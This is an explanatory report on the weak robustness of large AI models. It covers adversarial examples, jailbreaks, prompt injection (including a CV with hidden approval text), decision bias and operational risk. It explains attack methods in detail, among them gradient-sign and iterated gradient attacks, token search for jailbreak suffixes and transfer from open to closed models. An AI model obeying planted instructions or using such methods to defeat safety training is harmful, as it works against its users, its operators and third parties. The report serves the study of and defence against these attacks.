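# Weak robustness of large models: adversarial attacks, decision bias and operational risk

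## What do robustness, interference and decision bias mean?

Weak robustness is the tendency of a large AI model to change its output when its input changes in a way that should make no difference. A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that has learned from a broad range of data. The best-known ones are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and many of these now take images as well as text. A typing error, a reshuffled list of options or an irrelevant remark in a medical question may change the answer, and so may a sentence that somebody planted to change it. This matters more when organisations use the models to screen job applicants, assess loans, advise doctors or make purchases than when people use them for conversation, because an unstable answer can then cost money or do harm.

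Machine learning researchers mostly ask how well performance holds up under noise, while security researchers ask what an opponent could achieve. The two groups often use the same words differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gave these differences in terminology as one reason for publishing its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

### Tokens, prompts and agents

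Before a language model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over possible outputs, in the simplest case over the next token. To produce a reply, the software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

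Two facts about this procedure matter for robustness. The model usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same input can yield different replies even without any disturbance. The input is also discrete, so any disturbance of a text has to replace, insert or delete whole tokens, whereas an image can be changed slightly by making a pixel one per cent brighter.

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it starts to write, and the context window is the largest number of tokens that it can take in at once. The user's question is often a small part of the prompt. It usually follows a system prompt, in which the developer or the operator (the business that runs the application) describes the task and its limits. The prompt also includes the conversation so far and may include documents that a search program has fetched. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell,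 2026) explains that the model receives all of this as one continuous stream of tokens.

Developers divide this stream with role tags, which tell the model whether a passage comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. Each role carries a degree of authority. System prompts outrank user messages, and according to Ye and colleagues, the model should use what a tool returns but never follow instructions in it. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have another role for that reasoning, which the model is supposed to trust when it writes later text. In the documentation of its harmony response format, OpenAI ranks the roles for cases of conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls its wider framework for deciding which instructions apply the Chain of Command.

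A chat model produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, running code or making payments. The technical difference is small. The model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt and writes its next request. NIST identifies this loop as a weakness because whatever the agent fetches from an untrusted source becomes part of the input that determines its next action.

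### Robustness in the worst case and on average

Maloyan defines robustness as the ability to preserve correct behaviour under changes of the input that are small, without significance for the meaning, or otherwise admissible. A formal version needs only a little notation. Let x be an input, and let S(x) be the set that contains x and every variant of x that differs from it only in ways that should not matter. Write f(x′) for the model's output on a variant x′. Then:

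> The model f is robust at x if f(x′) is correct for every x′ in S(x).

The definition requires output to be correct, not only consistent. A model that rejects every loan application is consistent, but it fails the definition whenever an application deserves approval.

Most of the difficulty lies in defining S(x). Researchers often approximate it as the set of all texts within a maximum distance of x, called the budget. Maloyan lists three distances. Hamming distance counts substituted tokens in texts of equal length. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, with typical budgets of one to ten edits. Semantic distance compares lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each text's meaning, so a paraphrase can count as close even if it shares few words with the original.

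No distance measure fully captures which changes should matter. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" is a minimal edit, but it changes the right answer to a question about dosage, while a complete rewording may leave the answer the same. Semantic distance handles such cases better, but its value depends on the model that computes it, and Maloyan warns that these models disagree most in narrow specialist fields. Someone who knows the task still has to decide which changes are irrelevant to it.

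This definition covers the worst case, because a single failure anywhere in S(x) violates it. Average-case robustness is a weaker measure, the probability that the model gives a correct output for a randomly chosen variant. For example, a bank might use a model to assess loans, and one application might have 10,000 equally good wordings, of which the model judges 9,990 correctly. Its average-case score is 99.9 per cent, and a tester who tries 100 wordings at random will find no fault about nine times out of ten. Under the worst-case definition, the model fails on this application, and an applicant who can search for one of the ten misjudged wordings can exploit the error.

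The appropriate standard depends on the source of the disturbance. Typing errors are not designed to make the model fail, so the average is the natural measure for them. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) takes this approach. It treats disturbances as random variables and requires that performance stay unaffected with a chosen level of confidence, whereas the worst-case definition requires certainty. It also finds that random disturbances can push a model's internal features in a consistent direction instead of cancelling out, and that this push is a major cause of lost robustness. Even a low failure rate matters at high volume, since a rate of 0.1 per cent produces a thousand errors in a million cases.

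An attacker picks the variant that works, so the average over variants is a poor guide to robustness against attackers. Published measures often mix average and worst-case standards. Maloyan's local vulnerability, for example, takes the worst change within the budget for each input and then averages over inputs, so it describes a strong attacker facing a typical input.

### Where interference comes from

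Interference here means any outside disturbance of the input, accidental or deliberate. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use the word for concepts that share storage and so disturb one another, though "feature overlap" is a less confusing name for that. Outside interference comes in three kinds.

Natural perturbations arise without an attacker. People mistype, a hospital changes the layout of its forms, or a customer tells a long story before asking a question. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt sensitivity, groups its perturbations into changes to single words, padding around the prompt, added context and paraphrases. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes natural perturbations statistically, as a difference in distribution between the data a model receives in use and its training data. This description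 covers a single typo as well as a whole population of users who write differently from the people in the training data.

An adversarial input is one that someone has searched for or written to make a model fail. The attacker picks a goal, such as a wrong label or a forbidden answer, then repeatedly changes the input, keeping the changes that bring the output closer to that goal. In the classic version, the change is so small that a person would not notice it or would think it irrelevant. NIST traces the idea back to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and earlier.

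The disturbance can also be an instruction in material that the model reads, and it need not be small. A web page may contain a whole paragraph addressed to any AI system that processes it. Maloyan points out that distance budgets miss such attacks, because the attacks exploit the model's ability to follow instructions and do not depend on staying close to some original text. The formal definition can still cover them if S(x) includes documents with stray commands. A command inside a document should not change what the model does for its user, however long the command is.

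### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the attacker's access

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is an instruction, often hidden in a document or web page, that makes a model act against the intent of its user or operator. The two overlap in technique, and the software developer Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. A useful way to distinguish them is by who is harmed. A user who jailbreaks a model wants the output, and the harm falls on third parties, such as people the user then attacks with malicious code. Prompt injection harms the model's user or operator.

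In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An employer has a language model score each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate, without access to the employer's system, hides text in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats it as an instruction. David C argues that this is possible because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

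Some sources separate jailbreaks from prompt injection by a test other than who is harmed. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's capability, so a user who types an attack into the system belongs in one class and an outsider who plants text in a document belongs in another. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role. Sorting by capability and sorting by victim also give different results when a shopper talks a store's chatbot out of its pricing rules. NIST's approach groups the shopper with other users who type in attacks, but by the test of who is harmed this is prompt injection, because the store suffers the damage.

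How much an attacker can do also depends on access. With full ("white-box") access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can use them to calculate which changes push the output in the desired direction. With query-only ("black-box") access, the attacker can send inputs and see the outputs, like any customer. There are many levels of access in between, and even query-only access varies, since some services return the probabilities of alternative tokens along with the text. NIST describes query-only attacks as the most practical and explains that studying full-access attacks shows how a system holds up against the strongest attacker. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may need neither kind of access to the model that later reads it.

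The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal. It means little without the number of attempts allowed, since an attacker who fails can usually try again. It also depends on whether the test used static attacks, which come from a fixed list of known inputs, or adaptive attacks, which the tester adjusts to the defence. A defence that stops every static attack on the list may still do badly against adaptive ones.

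### Decision bias

Decision bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the position of an option in a list, the length of an answer or a confident tone. For example, a model judge (a language model that scores or ranks the work of people or other models) shows decision bias if it prefers whichever of two essays it receives first. Decision bias need not involve a social group.

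Discrimination is the case in which the irrelevant feature is membership of a group, such as an ethnicity or a religion, or a proxy for it, such as a name. Many people treat it as a separate subject because it has its own laws and history of harm. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists bias and discrimination as one risk and weak robustness as another. But the tests for the two are similar: testers change the feature, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the decision changes. They first have to decide whether the feature is relevant to the task, since a person's age should not determine whether they get an office job but may well affect the dose of a drug they need.

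The simplest measure of such movement is the flip rate, the share of paired cases in which an irrelevant change alters the decision. It equals one minus a quantity in Maloyan, the expected probability that a decision stays the same under small changes of the input. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 loan applications twice, the second time with one irrelevant detail altered, and 80 decisions change. The flip rate is 8 per cent. If 40 approvals have become refusals and 40 refusals have become approvals, the model is unstable, but the detail favours neither outcome overall. If 70 approvals have become refusals and only 10 refusals have become approvals, the approval rate has dropped by six percentage points, which is decision bias. The difference matters to a regulator or a competitor looking for a pattern, though perhaps not much to the applicants whose result changed.

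Because models pick their tokens partly at random, some flips would occur even with identical inputs. A careful tester therefore also submits each unchanged application twice and compares the two flip rates. A flip rate of zero shows only that the detail made no difference to the decisions in the test, not that the decisions were right.

### Operational risk

The term "operational risk" comes from banking. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* (2023), a chapter of the international framework for bank supervision, defines it as the risk that an organisation loses money because its internal processes, people or systems are inadequate or fail, or because of external events. The definition includes legal risk, including fines, damages and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

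The Basel definition suits large models rather well because it does not require anyone to decide in advance whose fault a loss was. A model that misreads a reformatted invoice is a failed system, an employee who approves the payment without looking falls under people and processes, and a stranger who hides an instruction in the invoice is an external event. One loss may involve all of them. But the definition covers too narrow a range of losses, since its purpose is to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. A patient who receives the wrong treatment, an applicant who never gets an interview and a customer whose private records leak have all lost something, even if the loss never appears in an organisation's accounts. This report uses operational risk in a wider sense that includes these losses.

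Interference leads to loss in four stages: a disturbed input, a wrong output, a wrong decision or action, and the loss itself. In the recruitment example, the hidden line in the CV is the disturbance, the inflated score is the wrong output, and the invitation to interview is the wrong decision. The loss falls on the employer, who spends time on an unsuitable candidate, and on the better candidate who would have had the place. The sequence can stop at any stage. The model may ignore the hidden line, or a recruiter may read the CV and disregard the score. A test that reports only how often the output was wrong therefore doesn't measure how much harm would have followed. With an agent, the sequence can be shorter because the output may itself be the action, such as a payment made before anyone has checked it.

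## How can a small change to an input overturn a model's output?

Many tiny changes to an input, each harmless by itself, can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction. The simplest case is a linear score, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a bank's software reads a scanned cheque as 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the software flags the cheque as a forgery if the total is positive.

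A forged cheque scores +0.5. The forger can change each brightness value by up to 0.01 without a clerk noticing. The forger lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a thousand changes reduce it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the software accepts the cheque.

Random changes of the same size barely move the score because they mostly cancel out. If each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. Reaching zero would take a shift about 16 times larger, so a tester could try random noise for years and never see this cheque pass.

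For n inputs, an average weight of size m and a maximum change of ε to each input, the worst-case shift in the output is ε × m × n, while the typical shift from random changes grows only with √n. The worst case is therefore larger by a factor of √n. Intuition from three-dimensional space is a poor guide because this factor is less than 2 for three inputs, but about 32 for a thousand and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers.

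Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found a nearly invisible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. When they tested handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left 51 per cent of the answers correct, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large left none correct. They suspected that networks contain rare "pockets" of error, which random sampling seldom hits. In the linear account, which came a year later, errors instead lie along a whole direction, and an attacker only has to find that direction.

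### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network may behave roughly like a linear score over small changes to its input, although it is not linear overall. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this happens because designers choose components that respond in nearly linear ways, which makes networks easier to train.

To attack a network, one needs the equivalent of the weights in the cheque example, and the gradient supplies it. Training relies on a cost function J, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of J lists how fast the cost rises as each number in the calculation increases. Training follows the gradient for the network's parameters in order to lower the cost. An attacker with full access leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient for the input instead. Write gᵢ for the gradient at input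 number i, and ηᵢ for the change that the attacker makes there. For small changes:

> J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

No ηᵢ may exceed ε in size. Each term in the sum depends on only one ηᵢ, so the attacker can choose them separately, and gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

> η = ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

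The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the sizes of all the gᵢ. The formula is exact for a linear score, and it gives the forger's changes from the example. It is an approximation for a deep network, but it needs only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a slow optimisation for every image.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and ink is 1, the error rate rose to 99 per cent, though people can still read digits altered this much. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On photographs, changing each colour value by 0.007, equal to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, was enough to change a large network's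 label.

Their control experiment supports the claim that direction matters more than size. They trained the deeper network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size and attacked it again. Its error rate was 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another, so training on noise gave it almost no protection. Training on attacked digits instead lowered the rate to 17.9 per cent. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* found, however, that the effects of random noise inside a language model need not cancel out, so such noise is not always harmless.

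### Repeating the step

One large step in a fixed direction works badly if the gradient changes along the way. The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again, and repeat. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with an iterated version of the method in 2016, which could also aim for a particular wrong label. The usual form today is projected gradient descent. With α as the size of one step, it runs:

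> next x = clip(current x + α × sign(gradient of J at current x))

If any number has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping sets it back to that limit. To aim for a chosen label, the attacker changes the input to decrease the loss for that label, instead of increasing it.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) runs its attack five times, taking 50 steps per run, each a quarter of the budget. Repeated runs help because the search can get stuck where every small step makes the attack weaker, although a better solution exists elsewhere. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the model is robust at that input, because the search may have missed the variant that works.

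### Searching through text

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change it by an amount like 0.01. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a point halfway between the embeddings of two words usually doesn't match any word, so the attacker can't enter it as text.

The objective changes as well. An image classifier picks one label, while a language model writes a sequence of tokens. The attacker therefore chooses a target output, y₁ to yₖ, and looks for an input x that makes it likely:

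> maximise p(y₁ given x) × p(y₂ given x and y₁) × … × p(yₖ given x and all earlier y)

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that targets only the opening of a harmful answer, in which the model agrees to help. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a model that has begun by agreeing is likely to continue with the rest of the answer.

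Their search method used the gradient as a guide. If an attacker can fill 20 token positions from a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, roughly the size that Stevinson and colleagues give for the open model Llama 3 8B, there are about 10¹⁰² combinations, far too many to try. Even changing only one of the 20 tokens gives 2.56 million options. The gradient provides a quick estimate of how much each replacement would help. The estimate is the difference between the new token's embedding and the old one's, multiplied by the gradient at that position. It is rough because it relies on a linear approximation that holds only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The search therefore uses the estimate to draw up a shortlist, runs the model on the candidates, keeps the best, and repeats the process. Zou and colleagues optimised one string against many requests at once so that it would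 also work on requests not used in the optimisation.

An attacker without access to the model's parameters can't compute a gradient, but can still pursue the same objective by sending queries. The attacker changes something in the prompt, sends it, and keeps the change if the result improves. This works best when the service returns token probabilities, because the attacker can then tell whether a failed attempt moved the model closer to the target. If the service returns only text, the attacker usually can't tell which failed attempts came closer. Attackers often solve this by having a second language model grade each reply and suggest the next rewording, which also keeps the prompts readable. Searching this way takes more queries, which the operator may notice or limit.

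Reinforcement learning trains a separate model to search for attacks. This attacking model writes prompts and receives a reward when the target produces the forbidden output. Training adjusts its parameters so that it writes the rewarded kinds of prompt more often. This may take a lot of compute, but the trained model can then produce new attempts with little. The main difficulty is getting started, because if every early attempt fails, all rewards are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often need a finer measure of partial success.

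People can attack a model without any of these methods. They read a refusal, guess what triggered it, and try another approach, perhaps over many turns of conversation. A person tries far fewer prompts than a program does but can make large, meaningful changes that a token-by-token search would be unlikely to find. Human attacks are also hard to describe as small changes to a harmless input. As in the cheque example, though, the attacker searches for whatever changes the output and can discard every attempt that fails.

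### Image and audio inputs

When a model accepts images, attackers can again change the input in small steps, which text does not allow. Software divides the picture into patches, and a network turns these into lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside the text. Each stage is smooth enough to compute gradients through. An attacker with full access to the model can therefore choose a target sentence, compute how every pixel affects its probability, and apply the iterated method unchanged.

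An attacker also has far more to adjust in an image than in text. The 224-by-224 image from earlier contains 150,528 adjustable numbers, whereas 20 text tokens give only 20 discrete choices. Sound is similar, since each second of a recording contains thousands of air-pressure measurements. An attack computed on a file does not always work in a deployed system, because resizing, compression or a poor loudspeaker may destroy a finely tuned change before it reaches the model. An attacker who knows about these steps can include them in the calculation.

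### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial input made for one model often works on another. An attacker can therefore compute gradients on a model with public parameters and use the result against one that only accepts queries. Zou and colleagues optimised text strings on open models and found that these also affected commercial chatbots whose parameters they could not see.

Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that inputs made to fool one network can transfer to another, even when the two are trained on separate halves of the data. They described the share of inputs that transferred as relatively large, but the rates varied widely in their experiments on handwritten digits. Inputs made for one linear classifier fooled a closely related one 87.1 per cent of the time. Between two networks with hidden layers, which differed only in size, the rates were 6.6 per cent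 in one direction and 20.3 per cent in the other. Random noise of greater size caused no errors in either network, so even these lower rates are above chance.

The linear account would explain why an attack built for one model can also fool another. If errors lie along a broad direction, the attack only has to point roughly in a direction that raises the second model's loss, and go far enough. Models that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights, so one direction should work against many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models make the same mistake. When a deep network and a simple linear-type classifier both misread an attacked digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. For the deep network and a much less linear model, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks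 gave little protection. The averaged model's error rate was 91.1 per cent under attacks designed against all twelve networks, and 87.9 per cent under attacks designed against only one of them.

These were small networks that classified digits. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) found that attacks transferred relatively poorly between networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when each attack used the smallest change that worked. That may partly reflect the choice of attack. Such a change only just crosses the first model's decision boundary, so a second model with a slightly different boundary may still classify the input correctly. Attackers who want transfer would make a larger change, or would optimise against several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did.

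### Is the network too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within certain regions of the input space and has a kink wherever two regions meet. If the strict version of the claim were right, an image and its attacked copy would lie in the same region, which researchers can check.

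*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every kink in a network's output along the straight line between two inputs. The line from an image to its attacked copy crosses many linear regions, so the network is not linear between them. This line also tends to cross more regions than one of equal length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of normally trained networks. On average, the gradient along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 per cent, which contradicts the weaker claim that the kinks are too slight to change the slope much.

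So the network is not strictly locally linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur regard the explanation's central assumption as false. But the arithmetic of the cheque example still roughly applies. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient value, not its size, so it can succeed with a poor estimate as long as enough of the small pushes still add up. That would explain why the method works well on networks that violate its assumption, and why repeating the step helps.

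Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer kinks, making them more linear than ordinary networks, which is harder to reconcile with the original claim. The two results are compatible if vulnerability depends on steepness. If the weights in the cheque example had been 0.01 instead of 0.1, the score would have been just as linear, but the forger could have shifted it by only 0.1. Linearity makes the right direction easy to find, and the combined size of the gradient determines how far a given budget will move the output. Neither linearity nor gradient size explains why training produces such steep responses to details that people ignore.

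### Predictive but fragile features

One answer is that the details are useful. In the cheque example, suppose that at each pixel forgeries differ from genuine cheques by only 0.02 on average, while individual cheques vary by about 0.1 for reasons unrelated to forgery. A single pixel then provides almost no evidence. But with the weights given earlier, the total averages +1 for forgeries and −1 for genuine cheques, with a typical spread of about 0.3, so it classifies 99.9 per cent of them correctly. Learning to use this signal therefore makes a model more accurate, but a change of 0.02 per pixel is enough to turn the average forgery into the average genuine cheque.

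Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

- useful features, for which y × φ(x) is on average at least some positive number ρ, so that the feature tends to agree with the label;
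- robust features, which remain useful on average even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input;
- useful but non-robust features, which help with ordinary inputs but which an attacker can turn against the correct label.

Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, including non-robust features, which a small change to the input can reverse. To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph in a training set slightly, until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the photographs looked unchanged but mislabelled, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Because the visible content was almost useless for predicting the label, a new network trained on these pictures could learn only from the small alterations. It was still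 accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of each class.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the fragile patterns instead. They rebuilt each training image to keep the features used by an attack-resistant network and took everything else from an unrelated picture. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness, which rules out the rebuilding procedure itself as the cause of the first network's robustness.

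The account also explains transfer, since two models trained on similar data will probably learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial inputs that use no such features, and that other causes may be at work. They claim that useful fragile features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages their use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are useful and questions whether patterns extracted from one kind of trained model should count as real features.

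The idea is more suggestive than established for language models. A word or layout that happens to accompany correct answers in the training data could serve as a fragile feature. But Ilyas and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, and their definitions depend on a clear set of permitted changes, which is much harder to specify for text.

### Feature overlap

A different explanation is based on how networks store concepts. Researchers who study the insides of networks often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. A layer with 4,000 activations has room for at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. As a side effect, activating one concept slightly activates others.

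If vᵢ is the direction of concept i and aᵢ its strength, a readout of concept j gives:

> aⱼ + the sum, over all other concepts i, of aᵢ × (overlap of vᵢ with vⱼ)

On ordinary inputs most strengths are zero, so the unwanted sum stays small. An attacker can increase it by activating many concepts slightly, just as many small pixel changes added up in the cheque calculation. If 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with the target by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the readout.

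Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a toy model they fully controlled. Each input contained pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. Since the right answer follows from a simple sum, the researchers could recompute it after every attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged. This avoids the usual difficulty of deciding which changes to an input should change the right answer.

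The researchers first worked out the best attack mathematically. It changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the two classes' directions. Projected gradient descent, which does not use this theory, found nearly the same changes. Their similarity to the predicted attack was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical direction, compared with 0.00 for random changes. When the researchers widened the layer to one dimension per class, the directions no longer overlapped and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

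In the toy model, the share of attacks that transferred between networks also depended on how the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their concepts differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When certain inputs tended to occur in pairs, the rate was 33 per cent. Correlations across all the inputs forced the networks into almost the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. This evidence goes further than the other accounts of transfer because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect on the transfer rate.

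Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used another toy model, which had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often features occurred together, because networks overlap rare features more readily. Vulnerability generally rose with overlap, apart from a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. They then reversed the experiment by training the models on attacked inputs. These models were more robust and had less overlap, but some were more robust than their amount of overlap would predict, so the pattern of overlap apparently matters too.

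Evidence from realistic image networks is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image model, with a narrow layer before the final classification. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack on one class would affect all the others, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Narrow layers also made the networks less accurate, with accuracy of 58.7 per cent at two dimensions and 89.3 per cent at ten. In another type of network, however, overlap grew in the same way while accuracy stayed much steadier. A similar correlation appeared without a built-in narrow layer when a standard training penalty on large weights led the network to use fewer dimensions. Part of this correlation is expected, because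 the predicted and actual effects both depend on the weights of the same final layer. The results show that overlap shapes attacks, but not that removing overlap would stop them.

Gorton and Lewis could not control overlap in a real image network, so they compared existing versions of ResNet18 that differed in robustness. To estimate overlap, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the activations from a small number of features. It reconstructed them more accurately for the more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less overlap. They also found that iterated attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as clean images did. Both results fit the theory, but reconstruction quality measures overlap only indirectly, and something else about robust networks may make their activations easier to reconstruct.

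In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a result that conflicts with these. Bereska and colleagues counted features by another method and found that training against attacks can increase the number of features in use, depending on how hard the task is for the network's size. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlap to vulnerability, but that it is not yet known whether this link is necessary or how common it is in deep networks. They also point out that the clearest experiment widened the layer. It remains unknown whether reducing overlap in a network of fixed size can improve robustness without reducing performance.

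Large language models have the conditions for overlap. Llama 3 8B, for example, selects from more than 128,000 tokens using activations with 4,096 dimensions. But the experiments of Stevinson and colleagues and of Gorton and Lewis use toy models and image classifiers. The survey's evidence from language models concerns fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples. Minegishi and colleagues found that such training can strengthen harmful features that overlap with the intended ones. When they removed the half of a training set that lay closest to toxic features, the number of misaligned replies from one small model fell from 87 to 57, roughly the same drop as when a language model filtered the data. This suggests that overlap has effects in language models, but the experiment changed the training data rather than the prompt. Feature overlap is therefore a plausible but so far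 undemonstrated cause of jailbreaks and of errors after a typo.

### Why refusals give way

The arithmetic of small changes does little to explain jailbreaks written in plain language, which can differ from a blunt request in every word. A model first learns from a vast amount of text, then learns to follow instructions. Safety training teaches it to decline certain requests, but it is still able to answer them.

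Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training can fail. The first is a conflict between objectives. A model has learned to be helpful and to continue text fittingly, as well as to refuse, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict strongly with the other two objectives. The second is poor generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the original training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without recognising that it should refuse.

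The two failures need different remedies. Adding safety examples in the neglected form should repair a gap in coverage, at least for that form. It would do less about a conflict of objectives, which arises even in familiar language and depends on how strongly training has weighted refusal against helpfulness. Giving refusal more weight, however, may lead the model to decline harmless requests.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had changed the probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of the reply. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. If something leads it to open differently, its later tokens are close to what it would have written without safety training.

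Suppose, for illustration, that safety training reduces the chance that a reply to a harmful request opens with agreement from 90 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose also that, after such an opening, the model still completes the harmful answer 95 per cent of the time. The model looks safe in ordinary testing because it gives a harmful answer in about 1 per cent of cases, but an attacker who can secure the opening succeeds in 95 per cent. Zou and colleagues' search increases the chance of that opening, so shallow safety training would explain why a target of a few words is enough.

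Qi and colleagues also tried to change the supposed cause by training a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that it learned to recover after a bad start. The model became more resistant to several common attacks, which is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison of probabilities alone. The explanation is still incomplete, because if a model fails to recognise a harmful request in an unusual form, there is no more reason to expect a refusal at the tenth token than at the first.

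The models in that study answered directly, but many current models write out their reasoning first, so a refusal may depend on a conclusion reached hundreds of tokens into the output. That could make safety training deeper or give attackers a longer passage to influence. Shallow refusals also matter less for prompt injection, because the planted instruction may request something ordinary, such as forwarding an email. When such an attack works, the more likely cause is that the model is confused about who is speaking.

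## Why do models obey text they were only meant to read?

An agent's model receives a web page in the same stream of tokens as the user's request, so only training keeps it from treating a sentence on the page as a request. Databases have a similar weakness, but the fix programmers use for them has no equivalent in language models.

Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and a careless programmer has it paste whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then change what the database does. This attack is called SQL injection. The programmer can prevent it by sending the command with an empty slot for the name and sending the name separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the slot, so it treats the visitor's text only as a name to look up.

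A language model has no separate input slot for text it should read but not obey. The word "send" starts out as the same embedding whether it comes from the system prompt or from a hostile web page. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding text, including the role tags, so a model can learn to treat the two cases differently, but it may fail to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

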